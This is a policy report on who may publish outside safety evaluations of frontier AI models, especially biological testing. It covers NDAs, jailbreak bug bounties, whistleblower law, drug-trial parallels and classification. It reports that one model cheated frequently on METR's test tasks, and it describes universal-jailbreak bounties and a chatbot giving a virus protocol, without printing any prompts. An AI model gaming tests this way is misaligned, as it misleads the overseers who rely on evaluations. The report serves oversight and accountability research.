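Relman's case also suggests that contracts differ. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, everything the unreleased chatbot produced would have been confidential, and he could not have described the conversation even in outline without permission. His contract may have been narrower, or the company may have agreed to let him speak. The public record doesn't show which, or identify the company.

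By contrast, a scientist in the Midwest named the product he had used in the same report, but withheld his own name because he feared professional reprisal. He had asked Google's Deep Research, a public product, for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word response. No contract prevented him from naming the product.

### Red-teaming networks and bug bounties

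OpenAI's red-teaming network was an earlier arrangement for individual experts. OpenAI's (2023) call for applications listed biology and chemistry among its fields and said a project might need as little as five hours in a year. Members worked under NDA, and their projects could "remain confidential for an indefinite period", which is stricter than the two-year limit in the researcher terms. Joining the network did not restrict members from publishing their other research, and OpenAI noted that it had published many findings from its earlier red teaming in model reports and blog posts.

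OpenAI also puts tests of products already on sale under NDA, both in the network and in its biology bug bounties. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would get a model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. The NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used the same wording, though the latter reduced the questions to five. OpenAI (2026) then turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, still with an NDA, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

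Testing for the GPT-5 bounty began on 16 September 2025, more than a month after the model went on sale. By OpenAI's description of its practice, a biologist who tested GPT-5 independently at that time could have published what she found. If she had joined the bounty and run the same prompts, the NDA would have covered them. In effect, the reward partly pays participants not to publish. Failed attacks also count as "findings", so a participant who spends a week attacking the model without success cannot tell the public that the safeguards held.

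Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes its restrictions in more detail. The programme pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets Claude to give detailed biological information, and it gives participants free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with the same filters that customers have. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they were chosen for it. They need express permission to disclose the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones".

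The last restriction is tighter than the Frontier Model Forum's advice, which would allow wider sharing of a jailbreak once the developer has blocked it. Anthropic, a member of the Forum, might reasonably answer that a technique it has blocked in Claude could still work on another company's model, or on Claude again with small changes. That would justify checking before release, but it is a weaker argument for a rule with no end date.

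Anthropic places no similar limit on itself. It may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, reports that 183 people in an earlier bounty tried to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Such figures are useful, but the company chooses which to release, and a participant who thought they were misleading could not publish the transcripts to prove it.

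### Evaluators' terms at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Bounty rules are public because companies have to advertise for participants. Contracts with institutional evaluators are harder to find, and outsiders mostly depend on summaries. For Claude Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic's evaluators may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work. Under security and privacy, the entry reads "Not specified". The definition of confidential information determines what the reviewer can strike out, so an evaluator's right to publish after review is hard to interpret without it.

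The index names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It says the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks and that testers had models without the filters relevant to their subject. These details help readers judge how thorough the tests could have been, but they don't show whether the testers are allowed to describe the unfiltered model now that the filtered one is on sale.

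The index found that xAI's model report for Grok 4.1 did not specify any external testing before release, so there is no named tester to ask about nondisclosure terms.

None of this shows that OpenAI's terms are stricter than its competitors'. OpenAI has published contract wording that critics can examine clause by clause, and a company that publishes less could be imposing harsher terms.

### Whether whistleblower law reaches contractors

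Some laws override a confidentiality agreement when a person reports a danger to the authorities. The most relevant is California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025. It bars frontier developers (companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power) from making or enforcing contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

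She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". That term includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

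A chatbot that behaved as Relman's did might well qualify. The company could argue that the information was publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which the definition excludes. Google made a similar argument to the New York Times about Esvelt's conversations with Gemini.

The law defines a covered employee as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Testing a model for dangerous biology is arguably that sort of work, but a virologist who does it as an outside contractor is not covered because they are not an employee.

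Legislators deliberately left out contractors. An earlier California Legislature analysis of the bill described protections for "employees and contractors" of large developers. The September 2025 analysis of *SB 53* lists the removal of contractors among recent amendments but gives no reason for it. Other amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected to the whistleblower protection as a whole, arguing that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry and that people would disagree about what counted as a substantial danger.

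California's general whistleblower law doesn't fill the gap. It also covers only employees, and only when they report something illegal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The institute adds that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for excluding contractors, consultants and external auditors.

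The institute sees two partial ways around this. First, a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, though that argument would be hopeless for a professor who works for a developer a few evenings a year. Second, New York's existing law is broader than California's. It covers contractors, and it also covers reports of serious dangers to public health where nobody has broken a law. Whether it would help a tester depends on which state's law governs her work.

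A contractor in California can still contact the state, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. Most incidents that meet the law's definition involve harm that has already happened, so a frightening conversation in a test would not usually count. The whistleblower chapter wouldn't protect her from a breach-of-contract claim either. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had warned officials of a real danger, but she would have to risk reporting before knowing whether it would.

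Even an employee gets no protection under SB 53 for talking to a newspaper, as Relman did. An employee's report to the attorney general is exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about such reports. The law may help somebody with the power to act learn of a danger, but it will add very little to what the public can find out about a particular model.

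### The developers' reasons

OpenAI's main reason for these agreements is that they make it possible to share confidential material with testers, and it is a strong reason. Outside assessors have received early checkpoints, unpublished test results, models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI also showed the UK AI Security Institute the design of its monitoring system and its internal policy on biological content. A published description of either could help an attacker get around it. If testers were free to publish whatever they saw, developers would show them less, and the tests would be worse.

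Private reporting also gives a company time to act. Esvelt, who does not defend the industry's safeguards, told the New York Times, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." Relman's tests led to changes, though fewer than he wanted.

A company's lawyers would probably also argue, though the excerpts don't include this argument, that somebody has to write the contract before anyone knows what the tester will find. Experts disagree about which outputs are hazardous, and an individual scientist could misjudge one and publish it. A blanket rule avoids that mistake but also covers a great deal of harmless material, which the company can release later, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's results.

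Results from an unreleased version can also mislead people. A headline about a helpful-only checkpoint would describe behaviour that no customer can get without breaking the safeguards. Evaluators can deal with this by stating clearly which version they tested, as SecureBio does in its reports.

These reasons justify secrecy before launch, and for much longer about the design of safeguards, but they do not explain why the contract terms should be confidential. OpenAI has published part of its terms with no obvious harm, and any developer could let its testers do the same.

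Results from helpful-only versions are the hardest case after launch. The public has an interest in them because they show what a successful jailbreak would expose. But developers provide these versions voluntarily, and might stop if testers were automatically free to publish everything at launch. A contract could instead let the tester state her overall conclusion at launch and keep the transcripts confidential. OpenAI's supplier terms require the company's permission even to state the conclusion.

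## Who may publish, and who may stop publication

Contracts range from giving a tester no route to publication to giving complete freedom to publish, with many arrangements in between. OpenAI's supplier terms are close to one end of this range. The table orders the arrangements by how much power the developer keeps.

| The tester's position | What the developer can do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
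| No right to publish | Keep everything secret | OpenAI's biology bug bounties, whose NDA covers all findings |
| Publication with approval | Refuse permission for the whole text | OpenAI's supplier terms; METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Review for confidential passages | Remove business secrets, but not findings | SecureBio's published policy |
| Comment without veto | Ask for changes, which the author may ignore | Some company-funded drug trials |
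| Unconditional right | Nothing | Tests of a released model through an ordinary account |

Outsiders will find it hard to tell an approval right from a review for confidential passages, because in both cases the evaluator sends the developer a draft and gets it back with changes. The difference becomes visible only when they disagree, since a developer with an approval right can stop the report, while one that may only remove secrets must allow the rest to be published even if it dislikes the content. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's terms as letting evaluators publish after review and possible redaction, which would fit either arrangement.

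For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the company. It wrote each company a private report and let the companies approve which non-public evidence would appear in the public one. A veto over evidence gives companies less control than a veto over conclusions, but readers have to take a conclusion on trust if they can't see the evidence for it.

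An unconditional right to publish belongs mostly to people who never needed the developer's help, such as a biologist with an ordinary subscription. Even they run some risk, because researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats, which has prompted calls for a "safe harbour" to protect evaluators (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

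### OpenAI's approval clause

OpenAI's research-publication clause allows only noncommercial uses and requires written approval before any "publication or disclosure", even if the supplier has removed every confidential detail. "Disclosure" is broader than publication and would plausibly include a conference talk or a draft sent to a colleague for comments.

The clause also provides that the supplier, here the tester, "retains" the right to use what she has made, or that OpenAI "licenses back" that right, "as applicable". A company can only license back something it controls, so OpenAI probably owns the tester's work under at least some of these contracts, and she would be publishing her own findings under licence.

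The excerpt doesn't define "commercial". A journal article would normally count as non-commercial and a paid briefing for a competitor would not, but public reports that an evaluator uses to attract paying clients are harder to classify. OpenAI has a fair reason for the condition, since it gave the tester access to an unreleased product and doesn't want her to sell what she learned from it.

The excerpt also contains no deadline for OpenAI's answer, no list of permitted grounds for refusal and no appeal process. Other parts of the contract may include these. The printed wording alone would allow OpenAI to refuse a paper for being unflattering, or not to reply.

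OpenAI describes its practice more generously, saying that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and tries to enable work that advances understanding of safety. In November 2025 it gave three examples of published assessor reports that it had reviewed: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on an earlier model, o1. None of these organisations specialises in biology, but reports by SecureBio, which does, came out later on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

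Confidentiality is a fairly well-defined reason to object to a passage, but accuracy leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a test measures a model's capability badly if the evaluator uses a weak "harness", the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's own coding-agent software. This is sensible advice, and following it would often make OpenAI's models look more capable and so more dangerous. But a company with these views could sincerely call a report inaccurate when the evaluator had only chosen a different method. The playbook covers what a good report should contain but doesn't discuss who approves it.

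### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of an approval right in practice. It covered software and AI research, not biology, but METR was unusually frank about its legal position. METR wrote at the top of its post that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had "required review and approval" because of the sensitive information involved.

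According to a footnote, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover confidential material and intellectual property, but not approval of conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

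METR's contract required approval for publication, but in practice the process was closer to a review for confidential passages. METR considers this kind of review very reasonable.

The part of the evaluation that could be blocked from publication was probably important. METR normally estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on the test tasks that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust.

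METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. If METR had reached an alarming conclusion from similar unpublished scores, OpenAI could have blocked its publication. The three estimates also show how much an accuracy review could matter, because a reviewer who insisted that only one way of counting was correct could have changed the headline figure by a factor of more than 20.

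METR said the review caused no problems, but it said so in a post that OpenAI had to approve, and a complaint about the review might have needed the same approval. OpenAI did let METR tell the public about OpenAI's power to block conclusions. Allowing that unflattering disclosure is modest evidence that the company exercised restraint. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a damaging finding, because METR's main conclusions were fairly reassuring.

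In a biological evaluation, the developer could also object that a passage was hazardous. Readers couldn't check a claim that a deleted paragraph would have helped someone grow a virus, whereas METR's readers can at least judge for themselves whether a time horizon looks like a trade secret.

### SecureBio's rule against hiding bad results

SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it says in its published principles that it controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. Developers may mark business secrets, but they have "no authority to redact our results" to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. When it considers disclosure appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report, or a shorter "assessment statement", alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

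OpenAI's account of its approval process doesn't mention an exception for SecureBio, but both statements could still be true. SecureBio may have negotiated its own contract that limits OpenAI to removing business secrets. Or it may have signed terms like the published ones and had an informal understanding like METR's. In that case "no authority" would describe SecureBio's principles, and possibly OpenAI's usual behaviour, but OpenAI would still have the legal power to stop a report.

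SecureBio's rules and OpenAI's printed supplier terms conflict most clearly over an unfavourable result from a model version that OpenAI never released. SecureBio's rules would bar the developer from concealing the result, but OpenAI's terms would make it confidential. SecureBio has published findings from a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so either OpenAI gave permission or their contract had different terms.

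A ban on redaction also doesn't stop a developer from refusing to approve a report at all. SecureBio could decline to work with that company again, but its principles don't specify whether its contracts would let it tell the public why.

SecureBio has contracts with developers. It mentions "contractual arrangements" when explaining that companies may not train their models on its tests. It hasn't published them, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had an approval right, how long it had to reply, or who decides whether a disputed passage is confidential business information. SecureBio could clear up much of this without publishing a contract by stating in each report, as METR did in a footnote, whether the developer had the legal power to block it.

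### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio's principles build on *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Its lead author is Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, and one of his co-authors is Samira Nedungadi, a research engineer at SecureBio. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1 of the standard, updated on 4 December 2025.

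Adan and colleagues summarise the standard for access as requiring that evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to do the job thoroughly. To meet these requirements, SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for versions with neither safety filters nor safety training. It can't compel a developer to provide either. It promises to tell readers if it considers its access inadequate, and it discloses which versions it had for each test.

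To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses its funding, refuses any money that depends on the result, and doesn't allow AI developers organisational or financial control over its research. These rules can't end small evaluators' dependence on large companies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first contributions. That could make an evaluator less financially dependent on the company it is assessing, but the company could still insist on a right to approve publication.

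The part of AEF-1 most relevant to publication is "analytic autonomy", which, according to Adan and colleagues, means control over an evaluation's scope, its methods and the presentation of its results. A company's power to veto the write-up is hard to reconcile with this, unless the company has bound itself to use the veto only to protect secrets. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI went some way towards that, but METR still thought its readers should know about the veto.

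SecureBio promises to describe its methods openly, but allows redaction of hazardous material and protected intellectual property. A dispute with a developer seems most likely over intellectual property, and SecureBio's principles don't specify who would settle it.

SecureBio says that it helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. It is less clear which other organisations have. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announces the network's launch event in San Diego, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Sending a speaker suggests that an organisation supports the project but doesn't commit it to the standard.

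AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators, so an evaluator cannot bind a developer by adopting it. But if many evaluators insisted on the same conditions, a developer would find it harder to replace an evaluator that refused to accept a veto. Regulation could add some pressure. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

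Adan and colleagues point to a further limitation of AEF-1, which is a way to judge a particular evaluation and so presupposes an evaluator with enough access to carry one out. They ask whether evaluators can get that access on their own terms and keep it. They studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that those with control over the design of a test, but not over the infrastructure needed to run it, never gained more than partial independence. The projects mostly had little to do with secret pre-release testing by well-funded organisations, so the result may not apply to such testing. But SecureBio is in a somewhat similar position when it runs its own questions on a model that the developer can withdraw.

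### Why so few disputes are public

In their published accounts of these arrangements, neither METR nor SecureBio reports that a developer blocked a biological evaluation. The closest case discussed so far is David Relman's. The restriction on him is documented, but he didn't tell the New York Times that he had tried to publish a report and been refused.

This is weak evidence that disputes are rare. OpenAI's supplier terms are confidential, so a scientist whose paper the company had rejected could not name the company, disclose the clause it had used, or reveal any findings from an unreleased model.

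Evaluators' own rules also limit what others can learn about a project. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover technical information, METR's relationships with AI companies, and its funding. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. METR has good reasons for this, since a leak could end its access. But if a disagreement arose during such a project, most of METR's own staff might not hear about it.

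Some disagreements would also leave little trace. An evaluator that expects a refusal may tone down a paragraph before submitting it, or leave out an experiment that it couldn't report. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even when nobody censors them. No biological evaluator discussed here has admitted to this, and it's hard to detect from outside.

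It would be just as careless to infer from the lack of public disputes that developers often block publication. They may rarely object to anything beyond a trade secret, which would also leave few disputes on the public record. Companies could improve that record by publishing how many reports testers submitted each year and how many the company approved, changed or refused. These totals wouldn't reveal any biology.

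### Approval rights in drug trials

Medicine has better evidence about who controls publication, because ethics committees keep the plans for clinical trials and some have let researchers read them. In many trials, a drug company pays academic doctors to test its product, so it has a financial interest in results that others help produce.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials*, compared 44 trial protocols from 1994–95 (the detailed plans researchers submit before a trial begins) with the published papers. Under 22 of the protocols, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 constrained publication in other ways, and four had no constraints. In 16 trials the company could look at the data as they came in, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

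None of the published papers mentioned the constraints on publication, although *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that one disclosed the sponsor's access to incoming data. The researchers also examined 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar constraints.

A company could hold up a paper without an outright veto. Gøtzsche and colleagues found protocols that let it demand new or repeated analyses if its results differed from the investigators'. It could also say there was no money for the analyses, or that they had to wait for patent protection. An AI developer with a right to check accuracy could cause similar delays by asking an evaluator to rerun its tests with a different harness.

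The study counted what companies had the power to do. It couldn't show how often they suppressed a trial, partly because the older group in its sample included only trials that had resulted in publication, as the passage quoted in Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) shows. That excluded any trial a company had kept from being published.

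Later studies found the same pattern in other samples. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read 647 protocols that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. The researchers had planned to count vetoes and reviews separately, the distinction that matters most for OpenAI and SecureBio, but the protocols' wording was so ambiguous that they merged the two categories.

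They also found that the papers for 197 of 268 published trials with a known agreement didn't mention it. In 25 papers, the authors suggested that there were no constraints, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained some. An organisation's public statement about its freedom to publish is therefore a poor substitute for the contract itself, although these findings don't show that AI evaluators misdescribe their contracts.

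Their figures also suggest that control over publication doesn't necessarily lead to suppression. The researchers found full journal articles for 60% of trials run by companies and for 60% of those run by academic investigators with some company support, even though the investigators had much more formal freedom to publish. This comparison doesn't account for other differences between the trials, or show whether companies influenced the content of the papers.

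The most recent of these studies, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes the kinds of control more finely. The researchers obtained documents for 42 Danish trials through freedom-of-information requests. Companies could review publications in 30 of the trials. Investigators had to comply with the company's comments in 13 and could ignore them in 14. Companies could delay publication in 21. Constraints were explicit in 29 of the 32 trials wholly sponsored by companies, but in only one of the ten with partial sponsorship. To see the documents, the researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from sharing their detailed data.

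### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer can sometimes plausibly claim that publishing a disappointing result would help someone build a weapon, but a drug company can't, because drug trial results rarely carry that danger. Rules that would be right for medicine, such as publishing all the data, would be reckless for transcripts from a helpful-only model. The comparison with drug trials works better for summary scores and conclusions.

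Clinical trials also differ from most AI-biology tests in having human subjects. People often join trials to help others, and under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, researchers have a duty to publish results from research on human subjects. Nobody can appeal to that duty when a test has no human subjects, but uplift studies do have volunteers, who might reasonably want to know whether a company can suppress the results. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that none of the patient consent documents in their sample included information about limits on publication.

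Drug companies submit trial reports to regulators, who can see results that never appear in a journal. AI developers decide for themselves whether to launch, and an evaluation blocked from publication might never reach anyone outside the company and the evaluator.

Delay is also more damaging in AI testing than in drug research. A drug may stay on the market for decades, so a paper published a year late can still change how doctors use it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had a version of its successor a couple of months later. If a company spent a year reviewing a report, most of its customers could be using another model by the time it finished.

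A developer can also have more control over publication than a drug company because it controls access to the product. Once a drug is on sale, other researchers can usually test the same compound. No outsider can repeat a test on a helpful-only checkpoint unless the developer agrees, so a single refusal to allow publication may remove the only independent evidence about it.

Even the medical studies met resistance. Gornall reports that Gøtzsche and his co-authors used Danish protocols because they couldn't get British ones, and that a national drug industry body later accused them of scientific misconduct. But they could work from an archive kept by committees that the companies didn't control. Researchers who wanted to repeat the study for AI-biology testing would have to start by asking developers and evaluators for their contracts.

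## Clearance, classification and export control

Governments add three legal barriers to joint biology testing that people often confuse: clearance, classification and export control. A developer can release its testers from a nondisclosure agreement, but it cannot declassify a government secret or grant an export licence.

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secret material, usually after officials have looked into their finances, foreign contacts and past. Information is classified when an official decides that releasing it would damage national security, and then only cleared people who need it for their work may read it. Export control restricts the transfer of certain goods and technical knowledge to foreigners. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export".

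Export control and classification are separate restrictions, and a person can satisfy one without satisfying the other. An American postdoc without a clearance can lawfully read export-controlled data on producing a toxin, while a German colleague in the same laboratory may need a licence. Neither is allowed to read a classified report on who is trying to make the toxin. The UK AI Security Institute also uses named lists of staff to limit who sees a company's material, and a result can be restricted to the people on such a list without being classified.

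### Nuclear secrets and biological knowledge

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, and it stays restricted until the government removes it from that category. Lawyers call this "born secret". Information on almost any other subject is classified only if an official decides to classify it and the government owns or controls it.

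In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the law binds a private person who works out a secret alone. A chatbot that combines public facts into a weapon design would raise much the same problem.

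Biology has no equivalent law. Scientists publish most of what they know about dangerous pathogens, partly because the same knowledge helps people make vaccines. US export rules list certain pathogens and toxins and the technology for producing them, but they exempt published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists are free to share. A model therefore reveals nothing controlled when it repeats a journal article. It might reveal controlled information if it supplied an unpublished step in making a listed toxin, although it is unclear how the rules apply to text that no person wrote.

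Researchers can also lose the fundamental-research exemption by accepting certain contractual limits on publication, such as a sponsor's power to withhold results for commercial reasons. If a university virologist gives a developer the right to approve publication, her foreign students could then need a licence to see some of her results. This example is an inference from the rules, not a documented case. SecureBio says that it follows export control regulations on its lawyers' advice, but it doesn't explain in its published principles how this affects its tests.

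The best-known dispute over export control in biology concerned a paper by Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence to publish it in an American journal. He applied under protest, got the licence and published. A Dutch court backed the government in 2013, but an appeal court later set that judgment aside on procedural grounds.

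### Anthropic's nuclear project

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services.

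The agency needed a secure copy because its questions might themselves be secret. If an official asks about one obscure step in making a weapon, anyone who reads the question learns that the step matters. Typing such a question into Anthropic's ordinary service would have put the secret on the company's servers.

Anthropic's 2025 model report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers nuclear and biological risks in the same chapter, but at very different levels of detail.

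| | Nuclear and radiological tests | Biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | NNSA; Anthropic ran no tests of its own | Anthropic, with partners including Deloitte and SecureBio |
| What Anthropic learned | High-level metrics and guidance | Detailed results, including outside experts' reports |
| What it published | That the partnership exists and informs its safeguards | Methods and findings for ten evaluations, with many of the thresholds |
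| What it withheld | All results | Some thresholds and results that it considers sensitive |

The biology pages include the scores from Anthropic's trial of weapons planning. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic also disclosed that it would have considered a fivefold increase a significant additional risk. Readers can disagree with that threshold, but Anthropic gives neither a score nor a threshold for nuclear risk.

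Anthropic shares its complete biological assessment with its outside red-teaming and pre-release testing partners. It could not do this with the nuclear assessment, because NNSA has never given it the details. Unlike a developer under an ordinary NDA, who knows the result but keeps it from the public, Anthropic does not fully know the result itself.

OpenAI instead used only unclassified information to test whether its o1 model could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. It concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help, but acknowledged that it couldn't properly assess certain steps without classified data. It thought a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. The public could read OpenAI's assessment, but the more complete one of Claude remained secret.

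### What officials can tell a developer

Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group failed to make a toxin because it purified the material badly. A cleared tester asks a model about that step, and the model answers correctly. The answer looks like routine chemistry to an engineer without a clearance, and the tester can't explain why it alarms her without revealing what the agency knows about the group.

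She could ask the company to block questions about purification. But the engineer wouldn't know which questions matter, and might block thousands of legitimate ones or miss a rephrased version of the dangerous one. An academic who studies the model would be told nothing. This example is invented, but the AI Security Institute says that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm.

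Much more information can flow from companies to government testers. Anthropic gave testers direct access to its classifier scores, which show how strongly its filters react to a conversation, and was in daily contact with them during critical phases, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Testers can also usually report that a jailbreak works, since a weakness in a company's filter is not in itself a state secret. It is harder for them to explain why the answer the filter was meant to block is dangerous.

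Some feedback can still reach the developer, as the nuclear project shows. After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, NNSA staff compiled a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine. They wrote the list at a classification level at which they could share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

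NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they then tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of these (FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the classifications were correct. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

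NNSA could correct Anthropic's mistakes without giving the reasons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have had an almost even chance of making no errors on those 80, so the result of zero false positives is less reassuring than it looks. On real traffic, the classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

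Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objects more fundamentally that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. In *Anthropic has a plan*, she calls the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". One reply is that a model might piece together something sensitive from public sources. NNSA's results could show whether Claude does this, but they are secret, so the public has no good way to settle the disagreement.

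Officials could give developers a similar list of warning signs for biology, which would be most useful where the danger depends on intelligence about a particular group. Most biological questions have less need for such a list because scientists without clearances can already explain why an answer is dangerous, as SecureBio's staff do, though they may not want to explain it in public.

### Who needs a clearance

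Government staff need clearances to see classified material, but not to test a model with questions drawn from open science. In its account of its security procedures, the AI Security Institute doesn't specify which jobs require a clearance. CAISI is part of NIST, a civilian standards agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements that support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, which would let CAISI use cleared specialists without clearing all of its own staff.

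People who work with Restricted Data at the US national laboratories need a clearance. President Biden's October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* directed NNSA to develop rapid tests of AI models' nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified threat information. It also called for classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats.

Vetting for higher clearance levels commonly takes months. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, which is too short to vet a virologist after a checkpoint arrives and still have her test it. A government therefore has to choose its experts well in advance, possibly before it knows which kind of biology will matter.

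Nationality excludes more people than delays in clearance do. The United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and Britain normally expects several years' residence for the higher levels. American biology laboratories employ many scientists from abroad, including some whose experience with a particular virus may be hard to replace. Cleared Americans also often have to submit related writing for government review before publishing it, even after they leave the job, and a professor might reasonably turn down a week of testing for that reason alone.

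### Cleared staff and classified networks at AI companies

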